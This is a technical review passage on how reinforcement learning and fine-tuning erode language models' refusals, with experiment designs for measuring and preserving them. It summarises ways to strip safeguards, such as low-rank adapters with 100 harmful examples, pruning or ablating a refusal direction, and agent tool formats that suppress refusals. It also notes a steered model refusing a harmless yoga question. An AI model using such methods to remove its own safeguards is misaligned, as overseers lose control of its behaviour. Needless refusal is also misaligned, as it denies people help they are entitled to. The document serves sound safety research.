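The first step makes the smallest change that guarantees success. If p is the current policy and S is the set of successful responses, any distribution q that always succeeds satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | S)) − log p(S)

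The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p(· | S), the current policy restricted to its successes. For the port scanner, p(S) is 0.2, so any policy that always writes working code has a divergence of at least 1.61 nats from the starting policy.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, rewards of 0 or 1, and a single decision per prompt. It also assumes that the errors in the second step add up to a finite total, and that the possible policies form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions) that includes a policy with perfect reward. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family.

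Two of the assumptions are also in tension. The proof requires every policy to give every response a nonzero probability, but a policy with perfect reward gives failed responses zero probability. Unless every response succeeds, the result can only describe a limit that training might approach.

Even if the theorem applied exactly, it would not guarantee that refusals survive on prompts where refusing counts as failure. For example, every policy that always writes a working port scanner when asked for one never refuses that request, including the policy closest to the starting model. Staying close to the starting model could still preserve refusals on other prompts, or before training reaches perfect reward.

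### The case for the advantage estimate

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points per task with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT but rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

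The first version of the paper argued that, through the advantage estimate, variation in the rewards automatically limits how much RL changes weights that matter for old tasks. The June 2026 version gives a simpler explanation. GRPO makes no update when all attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training the model towards the supplied answer even when the model already knows it or can't learn it. The researchers call this explanation "empirically motivated instead of formally proven".

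Chen and colleagues and *RL's Razor* both reply that REINFORCE trained only on successes, which has no such advantage estimate, also forgets little. That is good evidence against the first version but weaker evidence against the second, because this form of REINFORCE also makes no update when every attempt fails. Self-SFT is a better test of the second version. Its dataset contains no prompts that the starting model failed every time, yet it caused a lot of forgetting. But the dataset keeps prompts that the model already solves reliably, and needless updates on those could have contributed to the forgetting.

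When Lai and colleagues removed prompts on which the model's attempts had failed before training, the average drop grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This result is also hard to explain, because removing such prompts should matter little if they produce no updates. Some of the removed prompts may have become solvable later in training.

The SFT arm in that study also had a learning rate ten times as high as the RL arm's, which may account for some of the forgetting. SFT learned one of the tasks, questions about medical images, much better than GRPO, with 62.2% accuracy compared with 41.3%. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, they had to restart GRPO from earlier checkpoints on three tasks, so its final scores without the penalty make it look more stable than it was.

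On-policy data did not always prevent forgetting. Lai and colleagues tested ReMax, an on-policy algorithm that compares each attempt with the model's most likely answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning, ReMax lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 12.1 points, compared with 16.9 points for SFT. But when the prompt asked for a direct answer, accuracy rose by 1.0 point. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore reflect a change in how the model responds to one prompt template.

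### A simulation that reverses the ranking

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to investigate why RL forgets less than SFT, even though the mathematics would seem to favour SFT. SFT minimizes the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_θ), where π* is the ideal policy and π_θ is the model being trained. This penalizes the model for giving too little probability to anything the ideal policy might write. RL minimizes KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which lets the model concentrate on one kind of good response and abandon others.

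In the simulation, the ideal policy is a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The model starts near the old peak, and training continues until its overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old peak falls by 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the RL objective, so RL causes slightly more forgetting. If the model starts with two bell curves, RL moves the spare curve to the new peak and leaves the other almost unchanged, while SFT reduces the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. When the researchers started the spare curve further from the new peak, RL caused forgetting as well.

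Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the version with two curves. This seems plausible for refusals, since refusing and answering are distinct kinds of response. But the simulation has no prompts, so it can't represent a model that refuses some requests and answers others. It supports the idea that RL's advantage depends on what the starting model can already do, but doesn't show how well that advantage extends to refusals.

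### Replications and counterexamples

Studies of models that handle both images and text have mostly reproduced the main result. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to classify images. GRPO consistently caused very little forgetting, while how much SFT caused depended heavily on the learning rate. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* found that SFT on simulated RL attempts also preserved earlier knowledge better, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for saved attempts.

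Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, provide a counterexample to the claim that RL always causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained a separate model to rewrite expert solutions to mathematics problems, rewarding it more when a rewrite was correct, differed from other rewrites, and was more probable under the starting model. They then trained the starting model on the rewritten solutions with ordinary SFT. The table gives relative changes in average scores.

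| Starting model | Test | SFT on expert solutions | GRPO | SFT on rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mathematics | +24% | +4% | +22% |
| | General | −17% | −5% | −5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | +15% | +5% | +12% |
| | General | −18% | −4% | −5% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | +45% | +28% | +55% |
| | General | −19% | −10% | −7% |

On Mistral, SFT on rewritten solutions improved mathematics more than GRPO did and caused less forgetting. On the Llama models, SFT caused about as much forgetting as GRPO but improved mathematics much more. The rewritten solutions were fixed before SFT began, so the data did not have to be fully on-policy. Text that is likely under the starting model may be enough, at least if a good rewriter produces it.

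RL can also cause severe forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) introduced a benchmark for vision-language models that accounts for how recent the tasks are, how familiar they are to the model, and how much room it has to improve. Several RL methods caused catastrophic forgetting on this benchmark. This fits the simulation in which RL caused more forgetting when the new task was further from the starting model's abilities. Benchmarks of familiar tasks may therefore understate how much forgetting RL causes.

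On-policy sampling may not help if the training targets come from elsewhere. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses self-distillation, in which a model writes its own responses but learns from a teacher's probabilities for them. It derives that the model forgets more when the teacher's distribution differs from the one that would reach the same success rate with the least change to the model. The derivation assumes the link between drift and forgetting from *RL's Razor*, so it isn't independent evidence for that link.

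### What the averages leave open about refusal

Neither *RL's Razor* nor Lai and colleagues' study tested refusals of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, in their average, but did not report separate scores for them, even in the appendix.

That average doesn't show how much the safety scores changed. After GRPO on IFEval, Llama 8B's scores on the five tests fell by an average of 3.4 points, or 17 points in total. The two safety scores could each have fallen by 8.5 points while the other three stayed the same, or they might not have fallen at all. The result is good evidence that GRPO preserved the models' overall abilities, but weak evidence that it preserved their refusals.

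Large drops after SFT are also hard to interpret because SFT can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. In one conversation test, the starting Llama 8B beat GPT-4's answers 41.6% of the time. After SFT on the three tasks, its win rates were 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%, while after GRPO they stayed between 41% and 43%. A model that never wins may have stopped giving sensible replies, so an experiment on refusals should report its results separately.

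### The other model's refusal habits

SFT on another model's answers can also change refusals if that model refuses more or less often than the starting model. The starting model might learn to refuse less by imitating a permissive model, even if off-policy data are harmless in themselves. *Beyond SFT* (2025) shows how much the source of the data matters in training meant to improve safety. The STAR-1 dataset made reasoning models safer, while SafeChain and R2D-R1 had little effect or made them less safe.

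Filtering for correct answers doesn't solve this problem. It removes refusals from any prompt where refusing counts as a wrong answer, but it keeps features such as a long passage of reasoning at the start. *RL's Razor* used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to write its mathematics solutions. If a model trained on them refused less, the reasoning at the start might be the cause. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that SFT gives no extra weight to the early tokens that often decide a refusal.

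An experimenter can check for this in three ways.

1. Measure each answer-writing model's refusal rate on the harmful test prompts before using its answers.
2. Train separate arms on answers from a model that refuses often and one that refuses rarely, using the same harmless prompts. If refusals fall by similar amounts in both arms, the writers' habits are probably not the main cause.
3. Calculate how probable each set of answers is under the starting model, with separate averages for the first 10 tokens and for the rest. Two writers can then be compared at a similar distance from the starting model.

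A cleaner test of off-policy data uses only the model's own attempts. The experimenter can run GRPO with attempts sampled from weights that are 0, 10 or 50 updates out of date, keeping the prompts, reward and β the same. If refusals fall further with older attempts, out-of-date data are a likely cause. Older attempts also trigger more clipping, which may slow learning, so the runs may need different numbers of steps to reach the same task score. *RL's Razor* states that it did not study this kind of training.

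### Matching the arms on task gain

Comparing SFT and RL at one learning rate each can produce almost any ranking, because a lower rate usually reduces both learning and forgetting. The experimenter should try the same number of learning rates in every arm and save checkpoints often enough to compare refusals at the preset task score.

*RL's Razor* instead compared the best tradeoffs that each method achieved, keeping only models within two accuracy points of the best curve. This is a reasonable way to find out what a method can do. But in a refusal study, choosing the best of dozens of models will favour some that scored well by chance, so the experimenter should test the selected models again on new prompts.

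Matching task scores can also show whether an arm lost more refusals on its training prompts than the gain required. *Denser ≠ Better* derives the smallest drift that can raise a success rate from z to α:

z log(z/α) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − α))

The policy that achieves this minimum keeps different failures in the same proportion to each other. For example, a starting model might respond to a set of security prompts with working code 20% of the time, broken code 20% and refusals 60%. Raising the success rate to 60% halves the share of failures, so the policy with the least drift would refuse 30% of the time and write broken code 10% of the time. The minimum drift is 0.33 nats.

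Two arms could both reach 60% success while one refuses 28% of the time and the other 5%. The first has lost about as many refusals as the policy with the least drift. The second's refusal rate has fallen 25 points further than that policy's, and its extra drift is at least 0.82 nats. Off-policy data could explain the difference if the arms differ only in their data. This calculation gives no baseline for harmful prompts outside the training set, where a model can learn the task perfectly without losing any refusals.

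To limit the number of training runs, the experimenter can start with three arms: GRPO without a KL penalty, SFT on the GRPO run's saved successes, and SFT on another model's answers to the same prompts. The GRPO run produces the saved successes without extra sampling. If all three arms have similar refusal rates at the same task score, the intermediate arms are unlikely to be worth running. If refusals fall only in the arm trained on another model's answers, the best additions are Self-SFT and a second answer-writing model. If refusals fall in both SFT arms, Iterative-SFT can test whether fresher answers prevent the loss.

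## Freezing parts of the model during training

If RL lowers refusals by changing weights that the model also uses to refuse, then freezing those weights at their starting values should preserve refusals. Freezing experiments can test whether changes to a particular set of weights are necessary for the loss of refusals, and whether they are sufficient to cause it.

### Freezing, adapters and restored weights

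In a freezing experiment, the experimenter holds some layers, modules (such as all the MLPs) or individual weights fixed while RL trains the rest. Weight decay can still shrink these weights even if their gradients are set to zero, so the experimenter should confirm that they are identical before and after the run. If refusals fall anyway, training can lower refusals without changing those weights. The original run may still have lowered refusals by changing them, because training can find a different way to do so when they are frozen.

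A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, training changes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W contains. Training only the adapter tests whether such a limited change is enough to lower refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, removed nearly all refusals from six models with rank-16 adapters and 100 harmful examples. The experimenter can also put adapters in only some layers, or weaken a trained adapter by using W + λBA with λ between 0 and 1.

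The third procedure is to train normally and then copy some of the old weights back. Let m be 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others. The restored model is

θ_after + m · (θ_before − θ_after)

and the reverse, which moves only the chosen changes into the starting model, is

θ_before + m · (θ_after − θ_before)

If resetting the chosen weights to their starting values makes the trained model refuse as often as the starting model did, the changes to those weights were necessary for the loss of refusals. If copying the trained values of those weights into the starting model removes as many refusals as full training did, the changes were sufficient. Both tests examine the run that actually lost refusals, and neither needs any training. However, they combine weights that never worked together, so the resulting models may be incoherent. Each combined model therefore needs tests of task accuracy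 and coherence as well as refusals.

### Why the control is a random subset

Freezing a large part of any model slows its learning. Suppose full training lowers the refusal rate from 92% to 81%, and every weight contributes equally to the shift in the log-odds of refusing. Freezing a random 20% of the weights then removes 20% of the shift, and the model refuses 84% of the time. This is 3 percentage points higher than after full training, although the frozen weights had no special connection to refusal.

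The control should freeze an equal number of parts of the same kind. For layers, that means the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. For individual weights, it means the same number from each matrix, chosen at random again for each seed.

A random subset is an imperfect control because the weights that carry refusal may also matter more for the task than random ones do, so freezing them may slow learning more. Freezing also limits drift. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of robot navigation, dropped the KL penalty and relied on clipping and frozen parameters to limit how much the model could change. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used selective freezing during SFT to protect what a model had learned through RL, but acknowledges that a lower learning rate can also reduce forgetting. The experimenter should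 therefore also compare the frozen model with an unfrozen one at the same task accuracy and drift.

### How many weights RL really changes

A good control also depends on which weights RL changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models with their versions before RL, counting preference-training methods such as DPO as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, versus 6% to 15% for SFT. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers and matrices.

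The researchers then started again from the original model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, an on-policy RL algorithm, this model solved 72.2% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the model trained on all its weights, so changing this subset was enough to learn the task. But the study used its random baseline only to assess how much the changed weights overlapped between runs, so it doesn't show whether training a random subset of the same size would have worked equally well.

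*RL's Razor* traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many training programs use to save memory. Repeating the training in 32-bit precision (float32) gave the same performance without the sparsity.

Miahi and Belilovsky explained how small weight updates can be lost in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). A bfloat16 number can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of its own size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. The Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, it would take some 26 steps in the same direction before the stored value changed. The small changes can disappear unless the program also keeps a float32 copy of the weights, where they accumulate.

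Their measurements fit this account. In GRPO runs on mathematics, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that in the float32 copy of the weights from another GRPO run, only 0.54% stayed the same after an update. Together with the float32 result in *RL's Razor*, this is strong evidence that RL changes nearly every weight slightly and that rounding hides most of the changes.

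RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but the size of the difference depends on how change is measured. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure adapted to bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the unchanged share falls as RL continues. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway, while Miahi and Belilovsky consider the learning rate the main factor. RL usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to stay stable.

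Rounding affects the choice of control in a refusal experiment. A model that runs in bfloat16 uses rounded weights, so only changes that remain after rounding can affect its refusals. If 80% of the weights look unchanged, a random 5% of the model contains changed weights amounting to only 1% of the model. Restoring them would do almost nothing, and nearly any other set would seem important by comparison. The random set should therefore come from the changed weights and have about the same total squared change as the tested set. Even this match is rough, because the size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in the toy experiment of *RL's Razor*.

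### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter scores every weight in the starting model for its importance to refusal and selects the top 20%. Seven RL runs with no weights frozen have already lowered the refusal rate from 92% to 81%, so the experimenter begins with tests that need no training. All the figures are invented averages over the seven runs.

| Weights given their trained values | Task accuracy | Refusal rate |
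|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48% | 92% |
| All | 71% | 81% |
| All except the selected 20% | 68% | 88% |
| All except a matched random 20% | 68% | 83% |
| Only the selected 20% | 52% | 87% |
| Only a matched random 20% | 52% | 90% |

Restoring the selected weights recovers 7 of the 11 lost points, compared with 2 for randomly chosen weights. Applying only the changes to the selected weights causes a 5-point loss. These changes account for a large part of the total loss, but the other changes alone cause a 4-point loss.

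The experimenter then trains seven models with the selected weights frozen and seven with random weights frozen.

| Arm | Task accuracy | Drift on task prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 71% | 12 nats | 81% |
| Random 20% frozen | 70% | 10 nats | 84% |
| Selected 20% frozen | 66% | 8 nats | 90% |
| Nothing frozen, earlier checkpoint | 66% | 8 nats | 85% |

Freezing the selected weights kept the refusal rate 9 points higher than freezing nothing, but freezing a random 20% of the weights would have preserved about 3 of those points. Judging by the earlier checkpoint, a model with the same accuracy and drift but no frozen weights would have refused 85% of the time. The advantage of freezing the selected weights is therefore 6 points over the random arm and 5 points over the earlier checkpoint. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, the 95% confidence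 intervals are about 2.5 to 9.5 points and 1.5 to 8.5 points, respectively. The location of the frozen weights probably matters, though by less than the 9-point difference suggests.

The two new arms require 14 more training runs, while the restoration tests require only evaluations. It makes sense to run the restoration tests first and train frozen arms only if the selected weights beat the random ones.

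If restoring the selected weights had instead recovered most of the lost refusals, but freezing them had prevented none of the loss, the original run would have lowered refusals mainly through those weights. The frozen runs would have lowered them by changing other weights. Published freezing experiments suggest that this can happen.

### Freezing weights that carry refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the weights that matter for safety in two Llama 2 chat models. One of their methods scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights separately on refusals and ordinary answers, then selected those that ranked high only for refusals. In the 7-billion-parameter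 model, setting the selected weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, removed nearly all refusals, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

They then froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the same model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows refusal rates, which are calculated from their attack success rates.

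| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 9% | 6% |
| 19% | 60% | 9% | 6% |
| 48% | 66% | 9% | 6% |
| 67% | 77% | 15% | 11% |

Freezing clearly helped only with ten examples, and even then refusals fell well below their starting level. The comparison did not include a model with randomly chosen weights frozen, so the benefit may just reflect slower learning. The results with 50 and 100 examples are more informative, because the model lost its refusals even with about half of its weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

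Lee and colleagues tested this more directly. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state at one layer with the original's. Refusals returned abruptly once the replacement was deep enough in the network. They then froze every layer up to that depth, including 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal stayed near zero in all six models. In the Llama model, the depth at which refusals returned moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28, above the frozen layers. Fine-tuning had changed the unfrozen layers so that they overrode the ones below.

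The control froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. With fewer harmful examples, freezing the located layers preserved refusals better on average than the control did in all four models tested this way. Llama kept its refusals after ten examples but had lost them by 25. The choice of which layers to freeze therefore mattered for small amounts of harmful training, but stopped mattering for refusals as the amount grew.

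At 100 examples, freezing also increased the share of answers that were safe without being refusals, which the refusal rate does not measure. Across the six models, this share rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. In OLMo-2-13B, Llama Guard judged 23% to 63% of answers unsafe when the located layers were frozen, compared with 89% to 96% in the control.

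Lee and colleagues also tried a form of restoration in which they broke the change to each weight matrix into components and removed the two largest. This brought refusals back in four models whose short fine-tunes had changed only the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary changes to the training setup made the method less effective.

Both studies used SFT, and Lee and colleagues trained directly on harmful answers. RL on tasks that don't conflict with refusal should weaken refusals much less, so the results with few harmful examples may better indicate what would happen there. Lee and colleagues also note that an earlier layer-freezing method largely preserved refusals in tests on ordinary or deliberately backdoored data. Freezing might therefore preserve refusals in an RL run even though it fails when someone is trying to remove them.

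### Measuring and restoring a refusal direction

Refusal can also depend on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported such a direction in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.
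2. At each layer, and at each token of the chat template that follows the instruction, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Each result is a candidate direction, r.
3. Test the candidates on separate prompts and keep the one that best controls refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.
4. Scale it to length 1, giving r̂. To remove the direction from an activation x, compute x − r̂(r̂ · x) at every layer and token. To strengthen it, add r at the layer it came from.

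Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*Minionese* (2026) describes two studies that challenge the idea that a single direction controls refusal. One found families of directions that can control refusal, and the other separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. As noted earlier, removing the extracted direction can make a model refuse more. Researchers therefore need to test a direction in the model it came from before using it as a measurement.

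The choice of prompts also matters, because a direction found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts may capture the recognition of harm rather than the decision to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, then tests the resulting direction by adding and removing it.

To measure the effect of RL, the experimenter extracts the refusal direction r̂ from the starting model and calculates its dot product with the activation x, r̂ · x, for new harmful prompts in both the starting and trained models, using the same layer, token and template. The direction should stay fixed because a newly extracted one could absorb the shift. The experimenter should still extract a second direction from the trained model for comparison. If it differs greatly from the first, RL may have changed how the model computes refusal,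 and r̂ · x may no longer mean the same thing.

Suppose the average projection on harmful prompts falls from 8 to 5 while refusals fall from 92% to 81%. Both changes may have a common cause, such as a new style of reply. Internal measurements can also mislead because a model can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts without acting on the distinction. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds of prompt in the original models. After harmful fine-tuning, the same probe still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, although refusals had almost disappeared. Base models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well.

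A stronger test is to restore the projection by adding 3r̂ to the trained model's activations at the chosen layer, then measure refusals again. The reverse test subtracts 3r̂ from the starting model's activations at that layer. If adding 3r̂ brings the trained model's refusal rate back to about 92% and subtracting it lowers the starting model's rate to about 81%, training probably lowered the refusal rate by changing activations along this direction.

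The experiment needs two controls. Adding a random direction of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have changed refusals, and testing harmless prompts shows whether the model has just started refusing everything. The amount added also matters, because a large enough addition makes even an undamaged model refuse and so could restore refusals regardless of what had lowered them. Even a result that passes these checks doesn't show which weight changes moved the activations, or why the reward favoured those changes.

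### When refusals fall with every weight frozen

A model's activations can also move away from refusal without any training. *Tool Specifications Matter* gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same harmful requests in plain chat and in an agent's prompt. The model refused 58% of them in chat and 3% in the agent's prompt.

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, the researchers extracted a refusal direction from chat prompts and added the parts of the agent's prompt one at a time. At each stage, they measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one along that direction.

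| Prompt | Harmful request ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 92.7% |
| With a description of the agent's role | 93.3% |
| With instructions for using tools as well | 89.1% |
| With tool specifications as well | 74.0% |
| Chat lengthened to match the full agent prompt | 91.6% |
| Full agent prompt, with specifications as plain text | 88.5% |
| Full agent prompt, with specifications in nonsense words | 77.6% |

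The largest drop came from the tool specifications, the structured descriptions of what each tool does and which inputs it takes. Rewriting them as plain text reversed most of the drop, while replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the structure changed little. The format therefore mattered much more than the meaning or the length of the prompt.

To test whether the structured format caused the loss of refusals, the researchers also calculated the average change it produced in the model's activations on harmful requests, then subtracted some of that change while the model wrote its reply. Refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. When they doubled the amount subtracted, only 20.0% of replies were refusals and 77.5% were invalid. The result with the smaller amount is good evidence that the format contributes to the loss of refusals, although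 subtracting a random direction of the same length would have been a useful control.

The researchers then had four models judge each request before acting on it. On average, the models refused 45.0% of requests when this check used the structured specifications and 70.6% when it used plain text. Changing the format of the text recovered many refusals without changing the weights.

Context can also alter the apparent effect of a weight change. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer represent the refusal direction. The edited model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt and 22.6% when it had its default one.

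Before freezing anything, the experimenter should test the starting model in the trained agent's context, with the same system prompt, tool specifications and template. This test is equivalent to an experimental arm with every weight frozen. If the starting model refuses 92% of harmful requests in plain chat but only 81% in the agent's context, and the trained agent also refuses 81% there, the change of context accounts for the whole 11-point drop.

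## Following refusal through training checkpoints

Freezing and restoration tests show which weights matter for a loss of refusals, but not when the loss happened. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through a run, show when refusals fell and what else was changing at the time. Researchers can also start new experiments from a checkpoint.

### Saving checkpoints and choosing what to log

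Published testing schedules vary. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) describes a GRPO run with tests before training, every 40 iterations and at the end. The tests used 1,516 mathematics problems, 400 harmful prompts, 210 harmless ones and the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports the training reward at every step and the success rate on new problems every five steps.

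Many changes happen early in RL, so early checkpoints should be closer together. For a 200-step run, a reasonable schedule is steps 0, 5 and 10, then every 10 steps up to 100 and every 25 after that, which gives 16 checkpoints. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes in bfloat16. The optimizer state and a float32 copy of the weights add about 84 gigabytes, so it makes sense to save those only at the few steps from which the experimenter might restart training.

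| Quantity | How often | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and share of replies in the required format | Every step | When the model learns the task and the format |
| Share of training attempts that refuse, and their average advantage | Every step | Whether the reward is pushing against refusal |
| Response length and entropy | Every step | Changes of style, or a collapse |
| Share of GRPO groups with unequal rewards | Every step | Whether the model is still getting a reward signal |
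| Refusal rate on fixed harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | Every checkpoint | The outcome |
| Log-probability of refusal openings | Every checkpoint | Weakening that the refusal rate misses |
| Drift on task prompts and on harmful prompts | Every checkpoint | Whether refusals follow drift |

Agents also need a score for harmful tool calls at every checkpoint.

To measure refusal openings, the experimenter lists the phrases the starting model usually uses to begin a refusal and adds up their probabilities on each harmful prompt. If the total falls from 99.9% to 99%, the refusal rate barely changes, but the odds of opening with a refusal fall by a factor of about 10. Learning to begin with a reasoning tag will also lower the total, whether or not the model refuses afterwards, so the experimenter should measure the openings after the tag as well. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* showed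 that even a high probability of opening with a refusal doesn't guarantee that the model will complete the refusal.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In one run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy collapsed within four steps. All four attempts in each group later became nearly identical, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped. A flat refusal curve from such a run would not show that refusals can withstand training.

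Software faults can have the same effect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a standard GRPO library silently produced checkpoints that training had not changed. In another run in the paper, which rewarded only the final outcome, 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. Experimenters should therefore check that the weights differ between checkpoints and count the steps that had a signal.

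### Estimating when refusals start to fall

The first checkpoint with a statistically significant fall in refusals can serve as an estimate of when the fall began, but a larger test tends to give an earlier estimate for the same run. Suppose the refusal rate stays at 92% until step 30 and then falls by 1 percentage point every 10 steps. If the standard error of the change is 1.5 points, the fall typically becomes significant around step 60. If a larger test reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, the fall typically becomes significant around step 40.

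Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used a version of this estimate in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model express harmful intentions on unrelated topics, and compared each checkpoint with a model trained on secure code. Their onset point was the last checkpoint without a significant difference. On average, models had learned 93% of the task by then. However, a test with 720 responses per model would miss a small early difference, so the harm may have begun sooner. The onset point also varied between seeds. In one Qwen model, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The study used SFT and didn't measure refusals, but the same problems would arise with RL.

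A better method is to fit a line with one bend to all the checkpoints:

- R(t) = R₀ for t ≤ τ
- R(t) = R₀ − k(t − τ) for t > τ

R(t) is the refusal rate at step t, R₀ is the rate before the fall, k is the speed of the fall and τ is the onset, the step where the fall begins. The experimenter tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the prompts gives an interval for τ in that run. Each resample must keep a prompt's results from all checkpoints together, because a prompt's errors are correlated across checkpoints. Fitting each seed separately shows how much the onset varies between runs. If a straight line from step 0 fits about as well, the data don't show a distinct onset.

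When the refusal rate later levels off, the step at which it has completed half of its total fall is often easier to estimate. The experimenter can calculate the same halfway point for task accuracy and format.

When a test uses few prompts, noise can look like a trend across checkpoints. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the average safety reward on 40 prompts at six checkpoints. The average rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, then fell to 0.817 at step 300. If responses varied as much as they did in training, each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The paper describes the ranking of the checkpoints as uncertain.

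Single runs can also have large temporary dips. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, one run's safety score dropped to 0.429 shortly after step 100, and the cause may have been the judge, the seed or both. Smoothing makes a curve easier to read but can obscure when a change began. Eshuijs and colleagues smoothed their curves over 10 steps and summarized each with its largest gap. That works for finding large effects, but noise tends to inflate the largest of many gaps, and its size doesn't show when it occurred.

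### What each explanation predicts about timing

| Explanation | When refusals should fall | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward pressure | Once groups contain both refusals and rewarded compliance | Refusals become rarer in training |
| Changed form of reply | While the model is learning the new format | The fall levels off when nearly all replies use it |
| Incidental drift | As drift on task prompts grows | Runs at the same drift refuse about equally often, whatever the step |
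| Off-policy data | After old or outside responses enter training | Fresh responses slow or stop the fall |
| Interference in shared parameters | As the weights that carry refusal change | Restoring those weights recovers more refusals at later checkpoints |
| Nothing maintained refusal | Slowly, perhaps after task reward has levelled off | Different seeds move further apart |
| Flawed evaluation | When length or style changes | A second judge finds no fall |

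The prediction about format is the easiest to test, because models often learn a format quickly. In the GRPO runs in *GHPO* (2025), the format reward was close to its maximum early in training. Pressure from a format rule should therefore have most of its effect near the start. Learning to search can take longer. *Search-R1* (2025), which introduced a widely used way to train search agents, tracked a Qwen model that had not been instruction-tuned. The model's responses became much shorter during the first 100 steps, then longer as it learned to search more often.

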